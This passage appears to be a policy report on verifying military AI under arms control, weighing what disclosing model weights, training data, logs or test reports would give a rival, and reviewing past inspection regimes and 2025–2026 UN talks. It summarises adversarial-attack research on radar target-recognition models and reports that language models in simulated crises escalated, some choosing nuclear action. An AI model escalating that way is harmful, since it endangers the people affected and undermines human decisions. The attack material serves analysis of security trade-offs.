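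Source code can show a rival how to build its next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the know-how behind a model a "generative advantage", because a rival can apply it to many later models. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed for a given performance halved about every eight months because methods improved. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a conversation, so an inspector could memorize one and take it home. The rival would still need chips, data and engineers to use it, which a major military power has but a small state may not.

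The code that passes on a firing command is much less sensitive, although reading it might expose ordinary bugs that a hacker could exploit. Information about a model's architecture, or basic design, falls in between. In *RAID* (2025), a test of programs that detect AI-generated pictures, attacks developed against one model worked mostly on others from the same family of architectures. A rival that knows the family can therefore pick a better substitute model on which to develop attacks.

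### What training data reveals about sensors and sources

Lemeire and colleagues worked with MSTAR, a collection of radar pictures that two US military research agencies produced in the 1990s and researchers still use. The labels cover ten types of vehicle and target, including the T-72 tank and the ZSU-234 anti-aircraft gun. The collection also reveals the radar's frequency band and the angles from which it viewed each target. Seven of the ten types have no pictures at two of the four elevation angles.

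In a secret collection, all of this would be useful to an enemy. The labels would show which targets the owner cares about, and the gaps would suggest where its model is likely to be weak. Details of the sensor would also help. Lemeire and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the radar's technical specifications, and their method depends on good estimates of them. They also note that attacks may transfer less well when the substitute and the target were trained on different kinds of data. A rival with the target's own training data would not have this problem.

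Training pictures of a rival's equipment can also expose what a state knows about the rival and how it found out. Suppose a state has trained its drones on photographs of a missile launcher that the rival believes is hidden. If the rival saw the photographs, it would learn that someone had found the launcher. Their date, angle and sharpness might also reveal which satellite, aircraft or agent took them. The rival could then move the launcher or shut down the source. This would damage intelligence work unrelated to the drone, and retraining the model would not repair it. Such a loss is hard to measure in experiments, but states behave as if it were large. Lemeire and colleagues cite the confidentiality of operational data as one reason good radar collections are scarce, and even allies are reluctant to share such data.

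### Test results, operating limits and logs

A rival that knows only a model's overall test accuracy learns little about how easy the model is to fool. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on MSTAR, and these named vehicles correctly in 96% to 99.7% of test pictures. Their attack, which used full knowledge of each model, fooled the models 78.6% of the time on average.

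A diagnosis of how a model works is more useful. Zhang and colleagues started from evidence that radar models rely too heavily on the background of a picture and too little on the vehicle, so they concentrated their changes on the background. Their attack beat the best earlier one in their comparison, which averaged 74.1%, by about 4.5 percentage points. The new attack differed in other ways too, so the diagnosis may account for only part of that improvement. In this case, knowing the weakness only modestly helped an attacker who already had the weights. It could matter more to an army without them. If a test report showed that a drone often missed tanks in fog, the army could move its tanks in fog without calculating anything.

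Operating limits are the conditions in which the owner allows a system to work, such as a range of heights or viewing angles. Lemeire and colleagues designed an attack to work from any viewing direction, and it had a 69.1% success rate. When they gave the attacker the exact direction, the rate rose to as much as 99.2%, although they measured this only on the picture they had designed the attack for. Publishing the angles from which a weapon is allowed to attack would similarly leave an enemy fewer viewing directions to design for.

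Some limits on military AI systems reveal a weakness no matter how inspectors verify them. For example, proof that a drone cannot fire without an operator's command also shows that jamming its radio link will stop it from firing. A state accepts this risk when it signs an agreement that includes such a limit.

The evidence on usage logs is less direct. A full log records what the system observed and how it responded, so a rival could use it as a large set of answered queries for distillation. It also shows what the users were doing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic, which runs its models on a system it oversees, identified accounts whose use could have supported the development of biological weapons. An inspector with a command system's logs could similarly learn what the officers using it were planning.

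Even technical records can be revealing. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an attack that reconstructed a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption alone. A record showing only that a person approved each firing would reveal much less, particularly if the owner released it months later and left out the location.

### The argument over security through secrecy

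The transfer experiments are good evidence that states can overvalue secrecy. If an army can hide its vehicles from an unfamiliar detector by practising on a public one, the detector's owner gains little by refusing an inspection to protect it. But transfer also prolongs the damage from a leak, because an attack that works on several different models will probably still work after the owner retrains its own. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security depends on a short key that the user can replace if it leaks, but a recognition model has no equivalent of a key.

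Critics of secrecy also argue that outsiders find faults that developers miss. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, made this argument in a letter defending models with public weights. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of researchers who had five off-the-shelf language models play national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A defence ministry planning to use such a model would want to know this, and the researchers could learn it because they had access to the models.

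Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from a state's own commanders. An officer who knew only that one of Zhang's models was 98% accurate would have no reason to suspect that it relied on the background. More testing might not help if the developer always runs the same test. Djilani and colleagues found that a defence combining two models ranked second against the standard white-box attack, but was often weaker against outside attacks than much lower-ranked defences. A contractor that relied on the standard test would have missed this, and if the results were secret, nobody else could have pointed it out.

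These are strong arguments for letting more people examine military AI, but they do not show that a rival should be among them. The companies' argument works when the people who find faults report them, and a rival's inspectors would have strong reason not to. Openness can also help attackers directly, since the defended substitutes that strengthened the attacks on Swin-L were public models. Arnold, who has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, still wants the riskiest models and the methods for building them to be state secrets. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems. A defence ministry could give vetted testers the same kind of access and get much of the benefit without showing a rival anything.

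### Which disclosures cost the most

The ranking below is for disclosure to a capable rival. It relies on the experiments where they apply and on judgement elsewhere.

| Disclosure | Cost | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high | The rival can use the model and rehearse attacks on it | Strong for attacks on defended models |
| Training data that includes secret intelligence | Very high | It can expose sensors and sources, and retraining does not undo the harm | Mostly reasoning |
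| Training code and methods | High | They help the rival build later models | Expert judgement |
| Full logs of use | High | They reveal plans and tactics, and supply answered queries | Indirect |
| Detailed failure reports | Medium to high | They show when to attack, until the owner fixes the fault | One indirect experiment |
| Unlimited queries | Medium | They allow trial-and-error attacks and distillation | Strong |
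| Architecture and operating limits | Low to medium | They make it easier to prepare an attack | A few experiments |
| Firing-command code | Low | It contains little know-how, but may contain bugs | Mostly reasoning |
| Overall test scores | Very low | They do not show how to make the system fail | Strong |

Disclosures near the top could easily violate the bargaining model's security requirement, unless the inspection keeps the rival from ever holding the material itself. Most of those near the bottom meet that requirement but prove little about who decides to fire. The main exception is the separable firing-command code that Mittelsteadt hopes for.

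Vaynman's worry that a rival can combine scraps of information applies here too. The attack by Lemeire and colleagues needed a model to practise on, the radar's specifications, and pictures of the target. If a state judged each of these harmless by itself and released them under three separate agreements, it would give a rival everything the attack required.

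## Earlier arms control: what inspections revealed and prevented

Governments weighed disclosures like these long before they had military AI. In talks on warships, nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons, officials recorded what they feared an inspector would learn. Historians can now read many of those records and use them to test the bargaining model's prediction that states accept inspection only if it reveals little besides whether they are complying.

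### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships but did not provide for inspection. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1932 paper in which the British Admiralty considered inspection unnecessary, because nobody could seriously doubt how many ships a country had or how big their guns were. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Spies might miss a small excess of tonnage, but a small excess hardly mattered. The treaties held down competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

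To check limits on aircraft or armies, inspectors would have had to enter factories and depots, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Governments knew such inspections could work. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French admitted that the supervision had been effective, though Germany had lost the war and had little choice but to accept it.

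Britain refused to accept such inspections itself. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried that inspectors would show the French how little the promise was worth. American officials similarly feared that Japanese inspectors would see how weak the defences of the Philippines were. The powers never agreed on limits for land or air forces.

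Britain was hiding a shortage rather than a technique a rival could copy, and revealing it would have done damage partly by weakening an ally's confidence. A state whose military AI performs worse than others believe has the same reason to keep inspectors out. Overall test scores give an attacker almost no help in fooling a model, but a government might still withhold them if they were embarrassingly low.

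Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to the danger of inspection, which is probably only part of the explanation. France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior, and Germany left the disarmament conference in 1933 demanding equality. Inspections that posed no security risk would not have settled that dispute.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes need to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, and those inspectors might also spy. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and they never resolved their differences.

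The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left out underground tests. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the parties relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence.

Some invented numbers show why scientists could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose that instruments pick up 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose which to investigate at random. The table gives the chance that they visit the site of at least one secret test.

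| Secret tests among the 50 tremors | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |

Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but they could still miss violations. Whether a 28% chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating depends on what a cheater would gain from five tests and lose if caught, and governments can reasonably disagree about both.

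Nancy Gallagher calls adequate verification a political judgement, and the choice between three and seven is the kind of decision she means. According to Daley's summary of her historical account, politicians also exploited genuine scientific uncertainty.

In the debate over a complete nuclear test ban, both sides made scientific claims about "cavity decoupling", but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from those claims. Decoupling means muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. The effect is real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about the geology, the construction work and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult decoupling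 would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

This case fits the bargaining model less well than the interwar case does. Four more visits a year would have given American intelligence some extra opportunities, but it is hard to believe they would have changed the military balance. The disagreement over procedures may have mattered more, because procedures determine how much each visit exposes.

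An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing verification methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the resulting network has about 300 sensor stations and no known major failures. Despite this network, the treaty was still not in force when he wrote, because eight of the 44 countries whose ratification it required had not ratified it.

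### How inspectors told a banned missile from a permitted one

The INF Treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites, so the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study its permitted weapons as well. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended having no inspections at all.

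Both governments changed their minds in the second round, from 1985 to 1987. Washington designed narrower inspections. In Moscow, political leaders decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, which might embarrass the military if inspectors found it but would be of no use to an enemy in a war. Part of the trade-off between transparency and security had come from how the Soviet military described the danger.

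The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) allowed inspections only at listed sites, such as missile bases, storage depots and repair facilities, and kept inspectors out of production plants. After an initial check of the declared numbers, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

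Production still needed checking. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter on the American inspectors' work, describes American concern that an SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25's canister. The United States could therefore keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

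The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, sets out the procedure at the gate. Railcars shorter than 14 metres passed freely. Inspectors looked inside any longer car that the Soviets had declared free of large missiles. If a car did contain a large missile, inspectors measured its canister and took an X-ray through the wall. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister's front end opened to view and measure the missile.

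The X-ray could distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the length of the second stage. The history of the inspections gives this length as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25, whereas the treaty's own data list the SS-20's second stage as 4.60 metres long. The shorter figures probably exclude the curved ends, since the memorandum gives 3.07 metres as the length of only the cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage. Each pixel of the X-ray image covered 7.2 millimetres, fine enough to show a difference of 20 centimetres.

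The Soviets did not want the Americans to photograph the rest of the missile, so the agreed image covered only two strips, along the top and bottom edges of the second stage and a few centimetres beyond its ends. A band 139 centimetres wide through the middle of the missile was off limits. Soviet staff could shield everything outside the agreed area, and they placed radiation detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone. If the beam strayed, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, and then start again.

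The two sides still quarreled despite these precautions. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would store the X-ray data, among other things, and in March they sent three missiles out of the plant without letting inspectors scan them. The American secretary of state protested. Experts from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

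At missile bases, inspectors measured neutrons instead of using X-rays. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and a sealed canister on a launcher could have held either missile. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, from the same history, explains that the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons, which a detector outside the canister could measure.

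The inspectors first needed a reliable sample of each pattern. The Soviets presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each to measure. They then picked one of each type for the Soviets to open, to confirm that it held the right missile. In later inspections, the Americans took readings at up to ten points below a canister and up to four along its top. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 sample, the missile counted as permitted; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. They also had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice on each visit, whatever the readings.

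The detector also revealed some information about the warheads, because the strength and pattern of the neutrons depend on them. The Soviet Union accepted this disclosure in 1989, presumably because measurements through a canister wall revealed little. Later designs for warhead inspection add an information barrier, which would show inspectors only the final result.

By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The inspection rights ended in 2001, but the treaty's missile ban continued, and in the 2010s the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that American officials supported the charge by giving Russia details of the missile's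 test history, including the coordinates of the tests. Such details could help Russia work out how the Americans had monitored the tests, so an accuser can face a trade-off between proving a violation and protecting its sources.

Baker credits the treaty's verification system with detecting this violation, but inspectors had left years earlier, so detection must have relied mostly on unilateral intelligence. The treaty collapsed in 2019 even though the violation had been detected. Mayhew and colleagues think governments should raise such complaints early and privately, because each side becomes less willing to compromise once a dispute is public.

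### Iraq's palaces and security offices

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to verify that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it kept hiding most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The United States therefore had good reason to distrust its own intelligence and to want thorough inspections.

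Some of the sites inspectors needed to see also helped keep Saddam safe. His palaces were large and numerous enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards operated. Inspectors wanted to search the premises of the Special Security Office and interview its staff because it was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it was also responsible for Saddam's personal security. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman find that Iraq obstructed visits mostly at such sites.

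Saddam had good reason to fear the inspections. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the inspectors. Some American analysts suggested that Iraq was doing so to protect the regime, but senior officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

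Iraq shows most clearly of these cases that a state can be telling the truth and still find it too dangerous to prove. It also weakens the case for one remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest, a neutral inspector who reports only on compliance. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and a member state's intelligence service used them anyway.

Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted complete inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. They point out that American investigators searched the whole country after the invasion, at modest cost compared with the war. That search shows that enough inspectors could have found the truth, but it is weaker evidence about what would have satisfied the US government, which also wanted Saddam gone. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to be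 permanent as well as thorough.

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the nuclear sites that states declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb by working elsewhere. According to Baker, this failure led governments to let inspectors follow up tips from national intelligence agencies and visit more undeclared sites.

### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

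The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From the mid-1990s its members negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories and factories. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

Inspectors would have had to find out what an apparently ordinary facility was making. A fermenter, in Daley's example, can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building that houses it may also contain valuable commercial processes. Inspecting laboratories that work on defence against germ weapons could also reveal which diseases a country was unprepared for. The American government complained both that the protocol would not catch cheaters and that it would expose business and defence secrets. Giving inspectors more access would have made cheating easier to detect but put more secrets at risk. Daley also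 mentions disputes over export controls, so the danger of inspection was not the only cause of the failure.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also covers a large commercial industry, but its members accept routine inspections of chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the host cannot refuse. This is close to the "anytime anywhere" access that the United States had decided it could not accept for missiles.

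States can tolerate inspections because managed access rules let the host protect unrelated secrets during a visit. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to whether particular banned or controlled chemicals are present, so that the laboratory does not learn the plant's recipes. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

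Managed access suits chemicals because the convention lists the substances that matter, and an instrument can test for them without identifying everything else. A similar test is less useful in biology, because a legitimate laboratory may keep a dangerous germ for vaccine research, and inspectors who find no germ may have missed a tiny hidden sample that can later be grown into a large quantity.

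No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Managed access has therefore worked in routine visits and exercises, but it has not been tested against a government determined to hide a weapon from the state accusing it.

### How often states have agreed to verification

Five cases are too few to show how common these problems are. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Others provided only for consultation or for reports that nobody checked. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

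Arms control treaties don't always need an inspection clause. The interwar naval treaties went without one for over a decade. Wan and colleagues use the label "independent" rather loosely when they include the SALT agreements in the period that built up independent inspection. The superpowers monitored SALT with their own satellites and had no inspectors on the ground.

The companion study *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how intensive their verification was on paper. The score combines six features, with the most weight on the number of verification methods and the depth of access.

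| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | Land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range | 53.7 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.8 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germ weapons | 18.8 |
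| Antarctic Treaty | Peaceful use of Antarctica | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, because the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason to demand strict verification and equal ability to insist on it. The Antarctic Treaty suggests another explanation. Its members' observers may enter any station on the continent at any time, a freedom the superpowers refused each other for missiles. States could grant it easily because they kept almost no military secrets there. A score based mainly on the number and depth of formal procedures does not reflect how little states risked by allowing such access.

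New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring system for the first time in decades. Its inspections had stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Mayhew and colleagues worry that the skills needed to negotiate verification will fade before governments need them again.

That loss also matters for AI. Baker finds that every strong nuclear verification system followed a weaker one, and that the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones. Governments that wanted to inspect military AI would now have no working inspections between Washington and Moscow to build on, and Washington and Beijing have never had a comparable treaty.

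### What carries over to software

Baker argues that many objections to verifying AI are no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. Almost every country tells inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Both superpowers also let inspectors work close to secrets they were not supposed to see. However, his argument is about large-scale AI training in data centres, and it depends on inspection methods that are not yet developed. Nuclear inspectors also had a physical advantage, because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive.

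The X-ray at Votkinsk is probably the best model for inspecting a drone's software. Both sides agreed beforehand which part of the missile the inspectors could see, and the owner could check that they had seen nothing else. Mittelsteadt's proposal to open only the firing-command code would work similarly, but inspectors would still have to rule out a second trigger in the code they could not see. At Votkinsk, the inspectors did not need to know what was in the middle of the missile because the length of one stage was enough to identify it.

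Software would be easier than missiles to compare with an agreed sample. Two copies of a program are either identical or not, so inspectors would not need a 50% tolerance. They could compare cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes but do not reveal its contents. However, a matching hash shows only that a drone is running the agreed file. Someone would still have to establish what that file does, as the inspectors did for missiles when they had one of each type opened.

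INF inspectors could also resolve doubts without learning much that would help in a war. If the neutron readings looked wrong, they could look inside the canister at the front end of the missile. If a check on an AI model gives a suspicious result, the obvious next step is to examine the weights, but revealing those is one of the most damaging disclosures a state can make. Managed access, which lets a host cover a control panel while inspectors look at the pipes, is also hard to apply to AI. Nobody yet knows how to hide part of a neural network and still show what the whole network will do.

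Monitored gates are harder to reproduce for software. Large missiles could leave Votkinsk only by train, through one exit. Software can reach a drone by radio, cable or memory card. States could require every update to go through one monitored channel, but inspectors would then have to check each drone for other ways to load software. The inspection quotas of the 1980s would not help much, because an owner can change software between visits.

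Gallagher's account of the test ban applies to military AI with little change, so negotiators should settle early how large a violation inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Daley thinks AI will also need much shorter cycles of joint testing and revision than the two decades the test-ban scientists took.

Inspectors cannot verify the destruction of an AI model as they could that of a missile. American and Soviet inspectors watched crews burn, crush and blow up missiles, which could not then be used again. An inspector who watches an army delete a model cannot tell whether another copy exists. An agreement on military AI can therefore do little to limit what software a state possesses, and has to concentrate on what is running in its weapons and data centres.

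## United Nations talks and voluntary declarations on military AI

No multilateral agreement lets one state check what software is running in another's weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many have endorsed voluntary declarations on military AI, but none of the resulting texts provides for inspection. Fear of exposing secrets could explain the omission, but in public the major military powers have mostly objected to having any new rules.

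### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as booby traps and laser weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 decision to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in each of the next three years. A Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the principles the group has since agreed on. For example, members accept that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to lethal autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

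States struggled to agree on anything more specific. A 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because Russia, the United States and other countries opposed one, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). In 2023 the group worked past midnight trying to finish a report. In the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a Pakistani delegate recalls that delegates went through the text asking whether everyone could live with it, and deleted almost everything.

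The group then had from 2024 to 2026 to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so members could draft rules before deciding whether to make them legally binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. By September 2025, 42 members said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted 66 such members a year later.

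The group adopted its final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after cuts to the text. An earlier draft said that states "shall" not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. States could keep a few for training or for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates that some of them rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph. The dispute was about legal force rather than inspection, since the draft had not given anyone the job of confirming that a state had destroyed its weapons.

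In November 2026 the next review conference gave the group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* describes the agreement as softened because a proposal by seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, to start negotiations had failed. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible.

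### What states would have to disclose

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, has only one provision on sharing information with other states. It covers legal reviews, in which a government decides whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon. The draft encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices", while "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy. A state could follow this provision by describing how it conducts reviews, without revealing its conclusions about any particular weapon.

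According to another United Nations transcript, the British delegation told the September 2026 session that this exchange was the most valuable part of the paragraph because it could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. The exchange might at least show which states review their weapons. Ukraine pointed out that some countries outside the treaty that requires these reviews have effective procedures, while some of the treaty's members have none. A description of procedures would give an attacker almost no useful information, but it would not show that a state had reviewed a given weapon honestly.

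The December draft said that states should test their systems, including in realistic simulations, but not that they should share the results. It required "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that might violate humanitarian law. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", and Ukraine argued that the duty to investigate is not purely a domestic matter. In den Bosch instead shortened the provision to avoid "interfering in internal matters". Utrecht University, an observer, proposed that states keep operational logs so that they could reconstruct what a weapon had done, though its wording would have left the logs with the weapon's owner.

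The voluntary declarations ask for even less openness towards rivals. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 54 states had endorsed it by early 2025. Under its transparency measure, which Marijan quotes, a state's methods, data sources and design records should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", so the auditors would work for the armed forces they audit. Canada and Portugal lead a working group on transparency under the declaration, and Marijan suggests that the group could share its recommendations with states that have not endorsed it.

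The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) involve a wider group of countries. The Netherlands and South Korea started them, and China has taken part. At the third summit, in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, governments considered a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessments, robust testing and transparency about how armed forces make decisions when they use AI in conflict. Fewer than half of the countries present signed it, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), by Mark Tsagas. China declined to sign, as did the United States, which had signed earlier REAIM commitments.

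The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so its votes show more clearly how states divide. In December 2025 it adopted Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against, and China and Türkiye were among the seven that abstained. Resolution 80/58, on military AI more broadly, passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia again voting against. It set up three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

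| Text | What states should make visible | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| CCW draft, December 2025 | How they review the legality of weapons | Voluntary, and subject to security and commercial secrecy |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Methods, data sources and design records | Only to their own defence personnel |
| REAIM commitment, February 2026 | How they make decisions when using AI in conflict | Non-binding |
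| Resolution 80/57 | Views on autonomous weapons, in "further exchanges" | Each state chooses what to say |
| Resolution 80/58 | Views on military AI, in informal talks | Each state chooses what to say |

Nobody checks this information. Even statements of opinion can be hard to collect. When the UN secretary-general asked governments for their views on military AI, 31 states replied, compared with 73 when he asked about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have less developed positions on military AI, which is the broader subject. In his report on the replies, the secretary-general encouraged states to consider transparency and confidence-building measures within their own regions.

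### What governments have objected to

Türkiye made the clearest statement about disclosing sensitive technology. Shortly before the group adopted its report in September 2026, the Turkish delegate put on record that the report did not require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". The delegate's other points in the same United Nations transcript were that the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty and that references to human control should not mean constant direct control of a weapon. Nobody had proposed sharing source code, so Türkiye was guarding against a later interpretation of the text. Source code and training data can be among the most damaging things to disclose, and a government that expected the talks to lead to inspections would have had good reason to rule out such disclosure early.

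The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate opposed further restrictions on autonomous weapons without mentioning secrets. He said that existing law already covered these weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for more rules. He expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that the law of war exists to prevent. He also wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, which would leave inspectors with no common standard to apply.

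The United States has praised transparency while opposing binding limits. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that in 2021 the US delegation said a non-binding text would help clarify the law and promote responsible behaviour. In March 2024 the delegation called the CCW a "uniquely valuable forum to promote transparency". These positions are compatible because a government that discloses voluntarily can choose how much to reveal. According to AP, the United States and Russia resist binding limits because they want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

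China's reasons are harder to identify. Its delegate told the group in September 2026 that China had made concessions but still had concerns about specific paragraphs, without saying what those concerns were. Fear of exposure could explain this, but so could many other motives. In the same United Nations transcript, India wanted measures that armed forces could implement. It also raised the risk of diversion, in which a weapon ends up with someone other than its intended recipient. Controls on diversion usually require more information about transfers, so this concern suggests that India was not seeking secrecy.

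Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. It regretted the late cuts and called for negotiations on a protocol. It did not ask for inspections either.

Members also spent years on definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", although most states thought it might create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Bruun and colleagues think these disputes reflect states' interest in how many of their own weapons the rules would cover.

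The September 2026 text defines an autonomous weapon by what it "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. If states ever wanted inspections, this definition would make them harder, because a state would have to prove that its drones lacked a capability, not just that they normally waited for a command.

Inspectors would have little to measure under the prohibitions in the December draft. One bans using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Using the same drone might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a town, so inspectors could not determine whether its use was lawful from its software alone.

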